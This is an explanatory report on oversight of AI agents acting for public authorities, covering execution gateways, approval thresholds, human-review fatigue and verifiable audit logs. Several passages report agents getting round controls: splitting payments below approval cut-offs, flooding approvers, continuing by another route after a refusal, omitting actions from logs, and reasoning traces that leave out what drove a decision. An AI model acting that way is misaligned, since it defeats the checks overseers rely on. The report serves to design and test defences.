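| Admission by written rules alone | 1.84 milliseconds (median) |
| Admission with three automated validators | 185 milliseconds (median), 380 (95th percentile) |
| Gateway's check of signature and revocation | 0.15 milliseconds (median) |
| Time for a revocation to reach the gateways | 12.4 milliseconds (95th percentile) |
| Agreement with the engineers on which checks an action needs | 96.8% |
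| Reduction in actions that need a person, compared with human approval of everything | 68.2% |
| Unsafe admissions | 0.4% |

The last figure matters most and is the hardest to interpret. If it is a share of all 2,500 attempts, the prototype made ten unsafe admissions, which would fit admitting two unsafe contracts in each of the five runs. But He and Yu do not report how many of the 500 contracts were unsafe. Two missed contracts would be a tenth of the unsafe ones if there were 20, but only a hundredth if there were 200. They also list seven simpler arrangements for comparison, including human approval alone, but give no error rates for them.

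These short times were measured on a workstation with simulated targets, which add little delay. When He and Yu ran the later gateway against real cloud services, it added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a change on Kubernetes and 136.9 milliseconds to one on Amazon's cloud. Most of the Amazon delay, 85.3 milliseconds, came from reading the live state of the system. Creating the credential took another 46.7 milliseconds according to the paper's tables, although its text gives 105.2. Revocations took effect after 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most, because the gateway checks the current number only every five seconds.

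In a separate test, this gateway also refused all 9,000 bad requests, 1,000 of each of nine kinds, such as altered orders, reused certificates and outdated rules. All of these requests were sent to the gateway, so the test checked its logic but not whether an agent could act without going through it. He and Yu name an agent calling the cloud directly with a forgotten credential as a threat, but none of the nine kinds covered that case.

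In the benchmark for Sovereign Agentic Loops, He and Yu's earlier design, the prototype stopped every unsafe operation and executed all 7,500 harmless ones. The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds, including 6.8 for applying written rules. The design replaces real account numbers and network addresses with invented labels before the model sees any data, and translating the labels back took part of the remaining time.

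The gap between the earlier design's perfect score and the later one's 0.4% unsafe admissions probably comes from the test sets rather than from the earlier design being safer. The earlier benchmark contained only the two kinds of unsafe proposal that its prototype checks for. In the later one, engineers judged each contract for themselves, and an admission counted as unsafe if it violated either the safety policy or human intent. That test is harder and closer to the refund case, where the rules may not mention what makes the action dangerous.

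### Who vouches for the bank account?

In He and Yu's design, the institution's own software collects the evidence. In Salfeld-Nebgen's model of institutional attestation, the agent collects it, acting as a courier between the gateway, which he calls a hub, and the sources of the facts:

1. The agent declares that it wants to pay this refund. The hub returns a random identifier and a list of the attestations that it needs.
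2. The agent goes to each source. The source checks one fact and signs the result together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The agent submits the attestations. The hub verifies the signatures and checks that every attestation carries the right identifier, that none has expired and that none is missing.
4. The hub applies a written rule to the attested facts. If the rule allows the payment, the hub makes it or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so.

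The agent can carry the evidence safely. It cannot alter an attestation because it has none of the sources' signing keys, and it cannot reuse yesterday's because today's payment has a different identifier. The authority can add a new source without changing the agent because the agent reads the list of requirements each time.

Much depends on which sources the authority chooses. For the refund, it might require three attestations:

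| Fact | Who attests it | What the source really knows |
|---|---|---|
| The taxpayer is owed 1,840 euros, still unpaid | The tax ledger | The result of the authority's own assessment |
| The taxpayer chose this account | The taxpayer register | Somebody logged in as the taxpayer and entered the number three days ago |
| The account belongs to the taxpayer | The bank that holds the account | Whose identity the bank checked when it opened the account |

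The tax assessment is easy to check because the authority made it. The register's attestation about the account would be genuine but useless, since the thief put the account number in the register. The thief cannot, however, use the tax portal to change the bank's record of who holds the account. If the account is in the thief's name, the bank will not confirm that it belongs to the taxpayer, and the hub will refuse the payment. The rule must also compare the account in the order with the account in the bank's attestation, or the agent could present a true statement about the wrong account.

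This protects the 1,840 euros better than the 30-day rule because it still works if the thief waits 31 days. It also lets a taxpayer who really has changed banks get the money without delay. But thousands of banks, some abroad, would have to answer such requests and sign their answers, and a bank would learn that its customer has dealings with the tax authority. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that collecting several attestations may be too burdensome for routine operations. A sensible compromise would be to ask the bank only when the account number has changed since the last successful refund.

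The sources also have to be independent of each other. If the same administrator can edit both the ledger and the register, signatures from both provide little more assurance than a signature from one.

### False, outdated and incomplete facts

Suppose the thief opened the account with the taxpayer's stolen passport. The bank then confirms in good faith that the account belongs to the taxpayer. Every signature is valid, and the money goes out. Among the risks that remain after checks on the origin and age of evidence, He and Yu list signed false evidence from a compromised source. Salfeld-Nebgen calls the integrity of the sources a "foundational assumption". Both leave the problem to whoever runs the sources. Proofs don't solve it either. In an example from *Agenra*, a compromised directory returns a wrong address while the monitor applies its rule correctly.

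A monitor can also test whether a fact is plausible, wherever it came from. For agents that plan industrial maintenance, *ConfGuard* (2026) compares a value with a calibrated physical model of the machine. No such model exists for people's finances, but the authority could refuse a refund when the same account number has recently appeared in the files of several unrelated taxpayers. That would catch a thief who reuses one account, but not one who opens a new account for each victim.

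Facts can also be true during the check and false by the time of the payment. He and Yu's gateway reads the live state again just before it acts and allows the action only if

```
Distance(Project(E), Project(S)) ≤ ε
```

where *E* is the evidence in the certificate, *S* is the state now, *Project* keeps only the facts that matter to this contract, and ε is the change that the institution will tolerate. For an account number, ε has to be zero. When He and Yu set it to zero for everything in a simulated workload, the gateway refused 4.2% of requests, because any background change counted, even to a description or a tag. The tax authority would need to choose the facts with more care, so that a new account number blocks the refund but a new phone number does not.

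Salfeld-Nebgen relies mainly on expiry times. If the bank's attestation lasts two minutes, the facts can change for at most two minutes before it expires. He writes that this limits the risk but does not eliminate it, and that facts which can change abruptly need a very short expiry time or a fresh check immediately before the action. Even then, the facts could change between the last check and the payment. If the account number and the payment order are in the same database, the software can prevent this by locking the taxpayer's record until the payment is complete.

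A related problem arises if the gateway crashes just after sending the order, because on restarting it may have no record of whether the payment went through. He and Yu's gateway marks each certificate as used before acting, and it sends a unique token with the order so that the target can detect duplicates. It recovered from 50 simulated crashes without repeating any action. If the target cannot look up the token, the agent has to apply for a new certificate. This is safe for many cloud operations, but a refund could go out twice if the ledger did not yet show the first payment.

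Harmful combinations of permitted steps are the least solved of these problems. He and Yu use them to justify their design: an agent might open a firewall, expand an access role, roll back a service and export logs, each with approval, and together these steps could expose private data. Yet their formula for admission considers one contract at a time:

```
Admit(C) = Φ_policy(C) ∧ Φ_evidence(C, E) ∧ Φ_assurance(C) ∧ Φ_authority(C)
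```

The four terms stand for permission under the rules, sufficient evidence, completion of the required checks and valid authority to execute. None refers to earlier contracts. An institution could include the agent's recent actions in the evidence, but the design does not require this. He and Yu also let the institution suspend a whole class of actions and re-examine recent decisions, which helps once somebody notices the pattern. Salfeld-Nebgen, whose model has the same gap, recommends human review of unusual patterns.

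Palumbo and colleagues offer a partial technical answer. Their monitor keeps a graph of events and how they may have influenced each other, and its rules can refer to this history. One rule blocks a message to an outsider if the agent both read untrusted text and handled secret data before writing it, though either alone would be acceptable. The tax authority could similarly block a refund if another agent had changed the account number earlier in the same chain of events. Someone must think of the combination in advance to write such a rule. The rule also works only if the monitor observed both steps, so two agents behind separate gateways could still carry out a forbidden combination by each taking one step.

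### Delay and failure

A delay of 137 milliseconds makes no difference to a tax refund. On Amazon's cloud, He and Yu's gateway handled up to 240 requests per second, equivalent to about 20 million a day, before Amazon began to reject them. Waiting for a bank's attestation could easily take longer than the gateway's own processing. He and Yu consider their gateway unsuitable for controllers that act within microseconds.

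A harder decision is what the gateway should do when it cannot complete a check. It can fail open, letting the action go ahead, or fail closed, refusing it. He and Yu's gateway fails closed, refusing everything once it has been out of contact with the revocation service for five seconds. Otherwise an attacker with a revoked certificate could keep using it by cutting the connection. But failing closed also means that a fault in the gateway or the revocation service stops every agent. He and Yu ran three copies of the gateway and recommend spreading copies across several data centres, which makes an outage less likely but costs more.

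For refunds, failing closed is better for a few hours, because a late payment is much easier to repair than a stolen one. After several days, the authority may be breaking its duty to pay without undue delay. For some actions, refusal is itself dangerous. An agent that disconnects a hacked computer from the network must be able to act during an attack, when the revocation service may be unreachable. The authority should therefore choose the behaviour for each type of action. The Sovereign Assurance Boundary partly does this by requiring the check to fail closed only for actions with more serious consequences.

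The agent also has to learn of the refusal. *Kairos* warns that an agent may otherwise continue as if the action had taken place. The refund agent might close the case and write to tell the taxpayer that the money is on its way.

People will need some way to act when the gateway is down. *Sovereign Execution Broker* lets a certified operator sign an emergency order under separate rules, using credentials that no agent can reach, and the gateway raises an alert and records the order. He and Yu advise against emergency powers that bypass the checks, and prefer short-lived certificates for narrow tasks, followed by a compulsory review. Both approaches work only while the gateway is running. If the authority also keeps a credential for outages, the payment system has to accept it at all times, and an agent that found it could pay without any check.

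## Which actions should wait for a person's approval?

A gateway can hold a payment until a person approves it. Suppose the tax authority required approval for every refund, and its agent proposed 6,000 refunds on a busy day. At two minutes each, the reviews would take 200 hours, or a day's work for 25 clerks. A single clerk reviewing them all in an eight-hour day would have 4.8 seconds for each, and would be unlikely to notice that one account number was three days old.

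If no refund waits for approval, the authority is still liable for its payments, but no person has considered any of them or can explain why it paid the 1,840 euros. An AI system cannot be liable, and *Better together*, an article on the EU AI Act, describes human oversight as partly a way to put a natural person in charge of the system. Most schemes therefore sort actions by their likely consequences and require approval only for the serious ones. The six cyber security agencies call for approval before high-impact actions, and the United Arab Emirates sorts its government services by risk.

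### Scoring an action

He and Yu include such a sorting step in the Sovereign Assurance Boundary. Before the airlock signs anything, software gives the execution contract *C* a consequence score:

```
R(C) = αB(C) + βP(C) + γD(C) + δI(C) + ηU(C)
```

The Greek letters are weights, and the other five terms measure different kinds of risk:

- *B*, blast radius: how many resources, services and network zones the action affects.
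- *P*, privilege expansion: how much additional access it requires.
- *D*, data sensitivity: how far it could expose personal or regulated data.
- *I*, irreversibility: how costly and difficult it would be to undo.
- *U*, uncertainty: how much evidence is missing or doubtful.

The score, the institution's policy and the rules of the jurisdiction together determine one of six autonomy levels:

| Level | Name | Example | What has to happen first |
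|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Advisory | Diagnostic query | Nothing, because the agent can only read |
| L1 | Manual draft | Restarting a batch of programs | The agent drafts the action and a person submits it |
| L2 | Bounded autonomous | Restarting one program that stores no data | Written rules allow it |
| L3 | Governed autonomous | Adding servers, or returning to an earlier software version | Automated validators also examine the action and its evidence |
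| L4 | High-stakes autonomous | Changing a firewall, exporting logs | Validators and several people sign |
| L5 | Prohibited | Deleting audit logs | No agent may do it |

People take part only at L1 and L4, so a higher level doesn't always mean more human control. He and Yu publish no weights and no cut-offs between levels, though in one example a firewall change scores 8.5 and is assigned to L4.

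These numbers are invented, and the tax authority would have to choose its own. Each term runs from 0 to 10. A score below 3 means L2, a score from 3 to just under 4.5 means L3, and a score of 4.5 or higher means L4. The two actions are the refund and a proposal to replace the account numbers of 12,000 taxpayers after two banks merge.

| Term | Weight, version 1 | Weight, version 2 | Refund of 1,840 euros | 12,000 new account numbers |
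|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blast radius | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 |
| Privilege expansion | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 3 |
| Data sensitivity | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 | 7 |
| Irreversibility | 0.1 | 0.4 | 9 | 5 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6 | 3 |
| **Score, version 1** | | | **2.5 (L2)** | **6.4 (L4)** |
| **Score, version 2** | | | **4.9 (L4)** | **5.2 (L4)** |

Under the first set of weights, the refund goes out without anyone reviewing it. The second set exchanges the weights of blast radius and irreversibility, so the refund needs signatures before it goes out. The change to the register needs signatures under both sets.

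Under the second version, a refund to an account the taxpayer has used for years, with an uncertainty of 0, would score 4.3 and stay at L3, so the clerks would see mainly the doubtful refunds. But this works only if somebody has set the scoring software to treat a recent account change as a source of uncertainty. Otherwise the thief's refund could easily get an uncertainty of 0 too.

An agent can also stay below a cut-off by splitting an action into smaller ones. In tests reported in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), splitting a payment succeeded every time when the system had no limit on the total, and never when it had one. A system that scores each contract therefore also needs to keep a running total.

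### Who chooses the weights?

In He and Yu's design, security engineers decide which actions need a person's approval. They replay past incidents, compare the resulting classifications with expert consensus, and tune the weights so that uncertain cases move up a level. This is a sensible way to handle server outages, but at a tax authority or benefits office it would miss a lot, because engineers can only replay recorded incidents, which won't include a family that lost its housing benefit by mistake and never appealed.

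The formula also has no term for a person's rights. Blast radius counts resources, services and network zones, so wrongly ending one family's benefit would score very low, although the family might lose its home before anyone corrected the error. Under the first set of weights, even a completely irreversible action gets only one point for irreversibility. An engineer can estimate how hard an action is to undo, but has no technical method for deciding how many late refunds are as bad as one wrongful eviction. That decision also determines who has to wait and how many clerks the state pays.

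These are political choices, and someone who answers to the public should make them. He and Yu's design allows this, because policy can move an action to a stricter level but cannot waive the checks that its score requires. A legislature or minister could list the actions that always need a person's approval, such as withdrawing a benefit, and let engineers set the weights for everything else. The official who signs that list, or the mandate for the refund agent, would then be accountable for the actions that nobody reviews individually.

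### How often do people catch a bad request?

The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, a coding agent that until August 2026 asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high rate isn't alarming by itself.

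Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

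Anthropic's classifier, which automatically reviews an agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers stopped only six that the classifier let through, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not protecting their own work, so they may have been less careful than usual. Fatigue may not be the only cause of the fall from 17% to 5%, because testers who click through requests quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth. Still, a control that misses six out of seven dangerous commands would have to improve greatly before anyone could rely on it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

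Many users have stopped reviewing each step an agent takes. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that new Claude Code users automatically approved all its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching the agent and intervening when needed. That may be a good way to supervise programming, where earlier versions of a file usually survive, but interrupting an agent after it has sent a bank transfer doesn't reverse the transfer.

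Requests can also be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Since every report describes a failure, the figures do not measure how often review works.

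### Automation bias in public decisions

Officials more often receive advice from software than requests for permission. The risk is that they will follow wrong advice without questioning it or looking for other information, which is called automation bias. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for overseers to guard against it.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a violent partner will attack again. Women with higher scores get more protection, such as patrols and access to a shelter. Officers may overrule the score, but they accept it about 95% of the time, according to officials quoted in *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (The Star, 2024, carrying *New York Times* reporting). A judicial review of 98 killings found that VioGén had scored 55 of the women as at negligible or low risk. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The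 case of Viogén*, by Eticas, concludes from the 95% figure that the decision is in effect left to an algorithm.

The numbers can also be read less harshly, since officers should accept a score when it is right. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that about 85% of the more than 100,000 active cases in late 2024 were in the low-risk group. With so many low scores, some of the women killed would have had one even if the system worked fairly well. Still, the case shows that a right to overrule may change few decisions, even when a mistake can lead to someone's death.

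An experiment by European Commission researchers is stronger evidence because they controlled the AI's advice. In EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. In interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so some of them may not have been looking for discrimination.

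Other studies found less deference. Snow interviewed public administrators for *From satisficing to artificing* and concluded that most combined the software's advice with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few simply deferred. However, people may not notice or admit their own deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

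These results are compatible with the poor performance of Anthropic's testers, because someone who gets advice on a question is already thinking about it, whereas a permission request interrupts a person who wants to get on with something else. A clerk who approves refunds all day is somewhere in between. Reviewing is her job, but after the first few hundred refunds she is probably in much the same position as the testers.

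### Approval that shifts the blame

Suppose the clerk who has 4.8 seconds to review each refund approves the payment to the thief. When the agent used her account, she could say that it had acted in her name. Now the log contains her valid signature, and the authority can tell the taxpayer that a trained official approved the payment.

TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the EU's data protection supervisor, warns against using a human reviewer to deflect accountability in this way. It borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Elish. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system while the nearest human operator takes the blame.

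Naming the person responsible may still improve decisions. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites research in which people who expected to answer for their decisions examined them more thoroughly, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that social accountability reduces automation bias. But the second paper lists time pressure as something that may increase that bias. Making the clerk accountable will help if she has time, information and the authority to refuse, but otherwise it mainly helps her employer. A fair record would therefore include what was on her screen and how many requests she handled that day, as well as her signature.

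The most promising remedy is to ask less often and explain more. Anthropic's users reject only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. However, a plan such as "pay today's refunds" would hide the problem with the 1,840-euro payment. The clerk needs a separate request for that payment, where she can see that someone entered the account number three days ago, that the authority has never paid into the account, and that no bank has confirmed who holds it.

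Several methods reduce the number of approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer prompts when the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes can do little damage. Sandboxing does not suit refunds, because they require sending money outside the sandbox. Another method is an automatic reviewer like Anthropic's, but users may have little or no control over such reviewers, according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). The authority would do better to send most refunds through its own written rules. It should also limit how many requests an agent can make. In the tests in *Approve What, Exactly?*, attacks that flooded the approver with requests always succeeded without such a limit and still succeeded about half the time with one.

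A refusal also has to stop the agent from doing the same thing another way. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent carried on by another route. If the clerk refuses the refund, the gateway should block any payment of that claim into that account, not just the call she saw.

He and Yu require several signatures at L4. If each approver caught 13.6% of bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and the two worked independently, together they would catch about 25%. The real figure could be lower, because each may assume the other has checked properly. Two approvers are more useful when they check different things, for example if one examines the tax assessment and the other phones the taxpayer about the account.

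The clerk's signature covers a hash of the evidence. She can't read a hash, so she relies on the summary on her screen, and He and Yu don't treat the software that displays it as a trusted part of the system. If the summary leaves out the date of the account change, she signs for evidence that includes the date without having seen it. He and Yu say that binding each signature to one contract and its evidence prevents generic rubber-stamping, but they concede that people under pressure may still approve negligent changes.

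The authority can also check refunds that nobody reviewed after they have been paid. TechDispatch includes sampling and auditing among its practical approaches. If the authority re-examined a random 2% of its automatic refunds, it would have a 2% chance of finding the theft of the 1,840 euros. If thieves had redirected 50 refunds, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one and could then search for the rest. The authority could also test its approvers by occasionally sending them a false request that the gateway will never carry out. It would then know what share of bad refunds its clerks catch, and whether that share falls in the afternoon.

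## What record lets an outsider verify what an agent did?

Suppose the tax authority had a gateway and a mandate but had not yet written its rule about recently changed accounts, so the agent paid the taxpayer's 1,840 euros to the thief. The taxpayer complains, and a court appoints an auditor. The auditor did not see the agent act and has no reason to take the authority's word.

A useful log entry has to answer who acted, on whose authority, under which rule, on what evidence and with what result. With invented details, the entry for the refund might look like this:

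| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who acted? | `refund-agent-07`, with its key, software version and model version |
| What did it propose? | `pay_refund`, 1,840.00 euros, full account number |
| On whose authority? | Mandate `M-2026-1007`, signed by the head of refunds; no person's approval required |
| Under which rule? | Refund rules, version 41; decision: allow |
| On what evidence? | Tax ledger: 1,840.00 euros owed and unpaid. Taxpayer register: account number changed through the portal on 4 October 2026 |
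| With what result? | Gateway sent 1,840.00 euros to that account; payment system accepted the order on 7 October 2026 at 14:05:09 |
| Where is it in the log? | Entry 612,044, with the hash of entry 612,043 |

The date in the evidence is the most useful part for the taxpayer. It shows that the gateway had received the date of the account change before it paid, and that version 41 of the rules did not use it.

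*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a record with similar contents, divided into eight fields. The record keeps the proposed action separate from the command that ran, so if an agent proposed a refund of 1,840 euros and the software sent 18,400, an investigator could see the difference. It also includes hashes of the documents the agent had read, which let an investigator trace an injected instruction to its source. Separate fields also make a long log easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search for the check on a destructive command returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant entry.

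Some guidance calls for a less detailed record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a draft on agent identity from the IETF, an internet standards body. The draft's seven minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log that met only this minimum could show that the agent had paid a refund but not which account received it. More specific logging standards are in development. In September 2026, the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and a European one was awaiting approval.

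The log should also contain refusals. *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that without the surrounding context, an auditor can't tell a clean action from a retry that got around a rule. If the gateway had refused this refund twice before allowing it, the auditor would want to know what changed.

### Proving that one entry is in the log

A hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before, is slow to check. Suppose the log has one million entries and the auditor trusts only the last hash. To confirm entry 612,044, the auditor has to recompute the chain from there to the end, which requires data from all 387,956 later entries.

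A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until a single hash, the root, is left. With eight entries, an auditor who holds entry 3 can compute its hash, `h3`. The authority supplies three more hashes: `h4`, `h12` (which covers entries 1 and 2) and `h5678` (which covers entries 5 to 8). The auditor then computes:

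```
h34   = H(h3 ‖ h4)
h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34)
root  = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)
```

If the result matches the root the auditor already trusts, entry 3 is in the log exactly as shown. Changing even one digit of the entry would change `h3` and everything computed from it.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, so for *n* entries it needs at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. One million entries is slightly less than 2²⁰, so the proof needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash.

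A similar calculation, called a consistency proof, shows that yesterday's log is the unchanged beginning of today's. Both kinds of proof require the auditor to have the right root.

### Roots that the authority cannot take back

Like a hash chain, a Merkle tree does not stop someone who controls the whole log from rewriting it. An administrator at the authority who removed the date of the account change from entry 612,044 would only have to recompute that entry's hash and the 20 hashes above it, which takes a fraction of a second. Nobody can prove that the old root existed unless someone outside the authority has kept a copy.

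One remedy is for the authority to send the root every few minutes to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the time. The service receives only the 32-byte root, which reveals nothing about the refunds. If the administrator rewrites the log a month later, the new root won't match the one the service signed on 7 October. Racioppi plans to use timestamps from providers supervised under EU law, which courts presume to be accurate. The administrator can still alter entries made since the last timestamp. At one entry per second and a timestamp every 100 entries, that leaves at most 100 seconds to alter an entry before it is timestamped.

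The authority could still have two logs timestamped, one for the auditor and one for the court, and each would pass every check. To prevent this, the authority could send its roots to three independent witnesses, such as the national audit office, the data protection authority and a university. A witness signs a new root only after a consistency proof shows that the new log extends the one whose root it last signed. If the court and the auditor accept only roots with at least two signatures, the authority can't get two conflicting logs accepted unless a witness cheats, because any two pairs of witnesses share a member.

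Certificate Transparency is the working precedent for records that outsiders can verify. Websites prove their identity to browsers with certificates signed by organisations called certificate authorities. A careless or hacked certificate authority can issue a certificate for a bank's website to a criminal, and the bank may never hear of it. Certificate Transparency puts certificates into public logs built as Merkle trees, where the bank can look for any it did not request. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that the standard covers signed roots and consistency proofs. Observers can compare roots to catch a log that presents different versions to different observers. Zhang (2026) reports in *Right to History* that the system now protects billions of certificates.

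Outsiders can't search the refund log for mistakes the way a bank can search the certificate logs, because tax records are secret and certificates are public.

Another option is to publish the roots on a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing them for 100,000 entries, in batches of 100, would cost $6,885 on Ethereum but $2.30 on a network built on top of it. In their tests, only the version with published roots detected a forked log, but they did not test timestamping services or witnesses. They consider a blockchain justified mainly when the parties have not agreed on a neutral intermediary, so a tax authority and its national audit office have little need for a blockchain.

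Some prototypes for AI agents lack this outside part. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* describes one without witnesses or a public service. In *KYA*, Quadri (2026) seals each log entry with a secret key, which an auditor also needs to check the seal. Anyone who has the key can forge entries, so the log is useful inside an organisation but weak evidence in a dispute with that organisation. Quadri leaves verification by several parties to future work.

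### Right to History

Zhang argues that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of everything AI agents do on their own computers. The paper's prototype, PunkGo, is a small trusted program, the kernel, to which agents submit their actions. It is supposed to maintain five invariants:

- Append-only: the kernel adds entries but never changes or deletes them.
- Completeness: every action within an agent's permissions and budget gets an entry.
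- Integrity: the Merkle root always matches the contents of the log.
- Boundary enforcement: the kernel does not commit an action outside the agent's permissions.
- Energy conservation: no agent spends more than its budget of "energy", an allowance that most actions use up.

Zhang sketched proofs for all five, though no machine has checked them, and tested each with a handful of actions. In one test, Zhang bypassed the kernel and changed a stored entry, and the proof for that entry then failed. On a desktop computer, recording an action took a median of 0.7 milliseconds if the agent only read something and about 1.3 milliseconds otherwise. The prototype handled roughly 400 actions per second, so it could log a busy day's 6,000 refunds in 15 seconds. With 10,000 entries, a proof contained 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, and took 19 milliseconds to produce. A proof would still be small with a million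 entries, but the prototype could not build a log that large in a reasonable time. It reloads all the hashes for every new entry, which made even a test with 100,000 entries impractical.

The record can meet the paper's standard of "completeness" and still omit actions that an agent took or attempted. An agent runs commands outside the kernel and reports the results afterwards. The kernel checks the report's format but not its accuracy, and an agent that reports nothing leaves no entry. The kernel also doesn't record actions it refuses. Zhang relies on the energy budget to discourage agents from repeatedly testing their limits, and mentions logging refusals as an optional extension. A public authority should want that extension, because a series of refused payments may be the first sign that somebody has taken over an agent.

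PunkGo also does not protect against a person with full control of the computer. On a personal computer that person is usually the owner, so the owner can use the log to find out what an agent did but can't use it to convince a sceptical bank. The prototype can export signed roots for an outside witness, but Zhang has not yet built a service that receives them.

### Unaltered, complete and true

Vendors often describe a log as "tamper-proof", as if that settled everything. An auditor needs to separate four claims:

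| Claim | What cryptography contributes | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The record is unaltered | Nearly everything | Roots kept by outsiders |
| It is complete | It reveals entries removed after outsiders received a root | A second record that the agent's operator does not write |
| It is true | It identifies who made each statement | Sources with independent knowledge |
| It explains why the agent acted | Very little | The rules and facts behind the decision, and caution about the model's own account |

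A hash chain can show that a log has not been altered since it was written, but not that it was accurate when written. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a coding agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and writes its log. The harness kept a hash chain over its records but was made to falsify them as it wrote them. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification all 28 times, since nobody had altered the entries after the harness wrote them.

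Records can also be incomplete without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, omitted some of the model's tool calls from its saved records in 19 of 28 runs. It rejects a reply that contains several calls at once and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software.

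Comparing an agent's log with a second record is a more reliable way to detect alterations than reading the log carefully. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs, the best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%. The researchers then kept a separate ledger outside the harness and checked each record against the other. In one set of runs, using rules fixed in advance, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records. These were coding tasks in a laboratory, but the method is familiar from bookkeeping.

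Zhao proves that the second record is necessary. An agent could write identical logs on two days but make an improper payment on the second and leave it out. An auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict on both days, so the auditor can never conclude that every payment followed the rules. Hashes and signatures don't help, because the omitted payment changes none of them. Zhao therefore allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. One proven violation contradicts a claim of compliance, but supporting the claim requires evidence that nothing is missing from the log.

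For refunds, the bank that sends the money can supply this evidence. If the bank's statement lists 6,001 payments for the day and the log lists 6,000, one payment is missing from the log. If the log has the extra payment, either the payment failed or somebody invented the entry. But the bank has no record of refunds the gateway refused, so finding wrongly blocked refunds requires comparing the claims people filed with the decisions in the log.

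The authority also has to state its claim precisely enough to test. An auditor can test the claim that every refund `refund-agent-07` paid in October 2026 complied with version 41 of the rules, as shown by the gateway's log and the bank's statement, but not the claim that "our agent is safe". Zhao wants operators to fix five things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy, the period, the records, who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds.

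Approvals illustrate why it matters who writes the record. In Zhao's invented case, a firm says a person approves every external email. For one email, the log shows that someone clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no record of granting one. Under the firm's policy, the confirmation does not count. Similarly, if a clerk approves a refund, the system she logs in to, rather than the agent, should record the approval.

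Truth is the most difficult of the first three claims. The taxpayer never chose the account, but every line of the refund entry is still correct because the entry attributes the change to a session on the portal. If the entry had read "taxpayer changed account", the log would contain a false statement with a valid signature. Logs should therefore record what a source reported and leave out conclusions the source could not know. To find out who was using the portal, the auditor has to ask the taxpayer, the bank that holds the account or the police.

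### The model's own account of its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Suppose the refund agent wrote, "The claim is approved and the amount matches the ledger. Pay." This looks like an explanation, and an auditor might want it in the log.

A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached a decision. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) finds that models often reach correct answers to school mathematics problems through invalid written steps, especially on harder problems, even though nothing in the test gave them a reason to hide anything. *Lie to Me* (2026) and *Reasoning Theater* (2026) both cite earlier findings that models can leave out factors that drove their decisions. So the refund agent may have read the date of the account change, or an injected instruction, without mentioning it.

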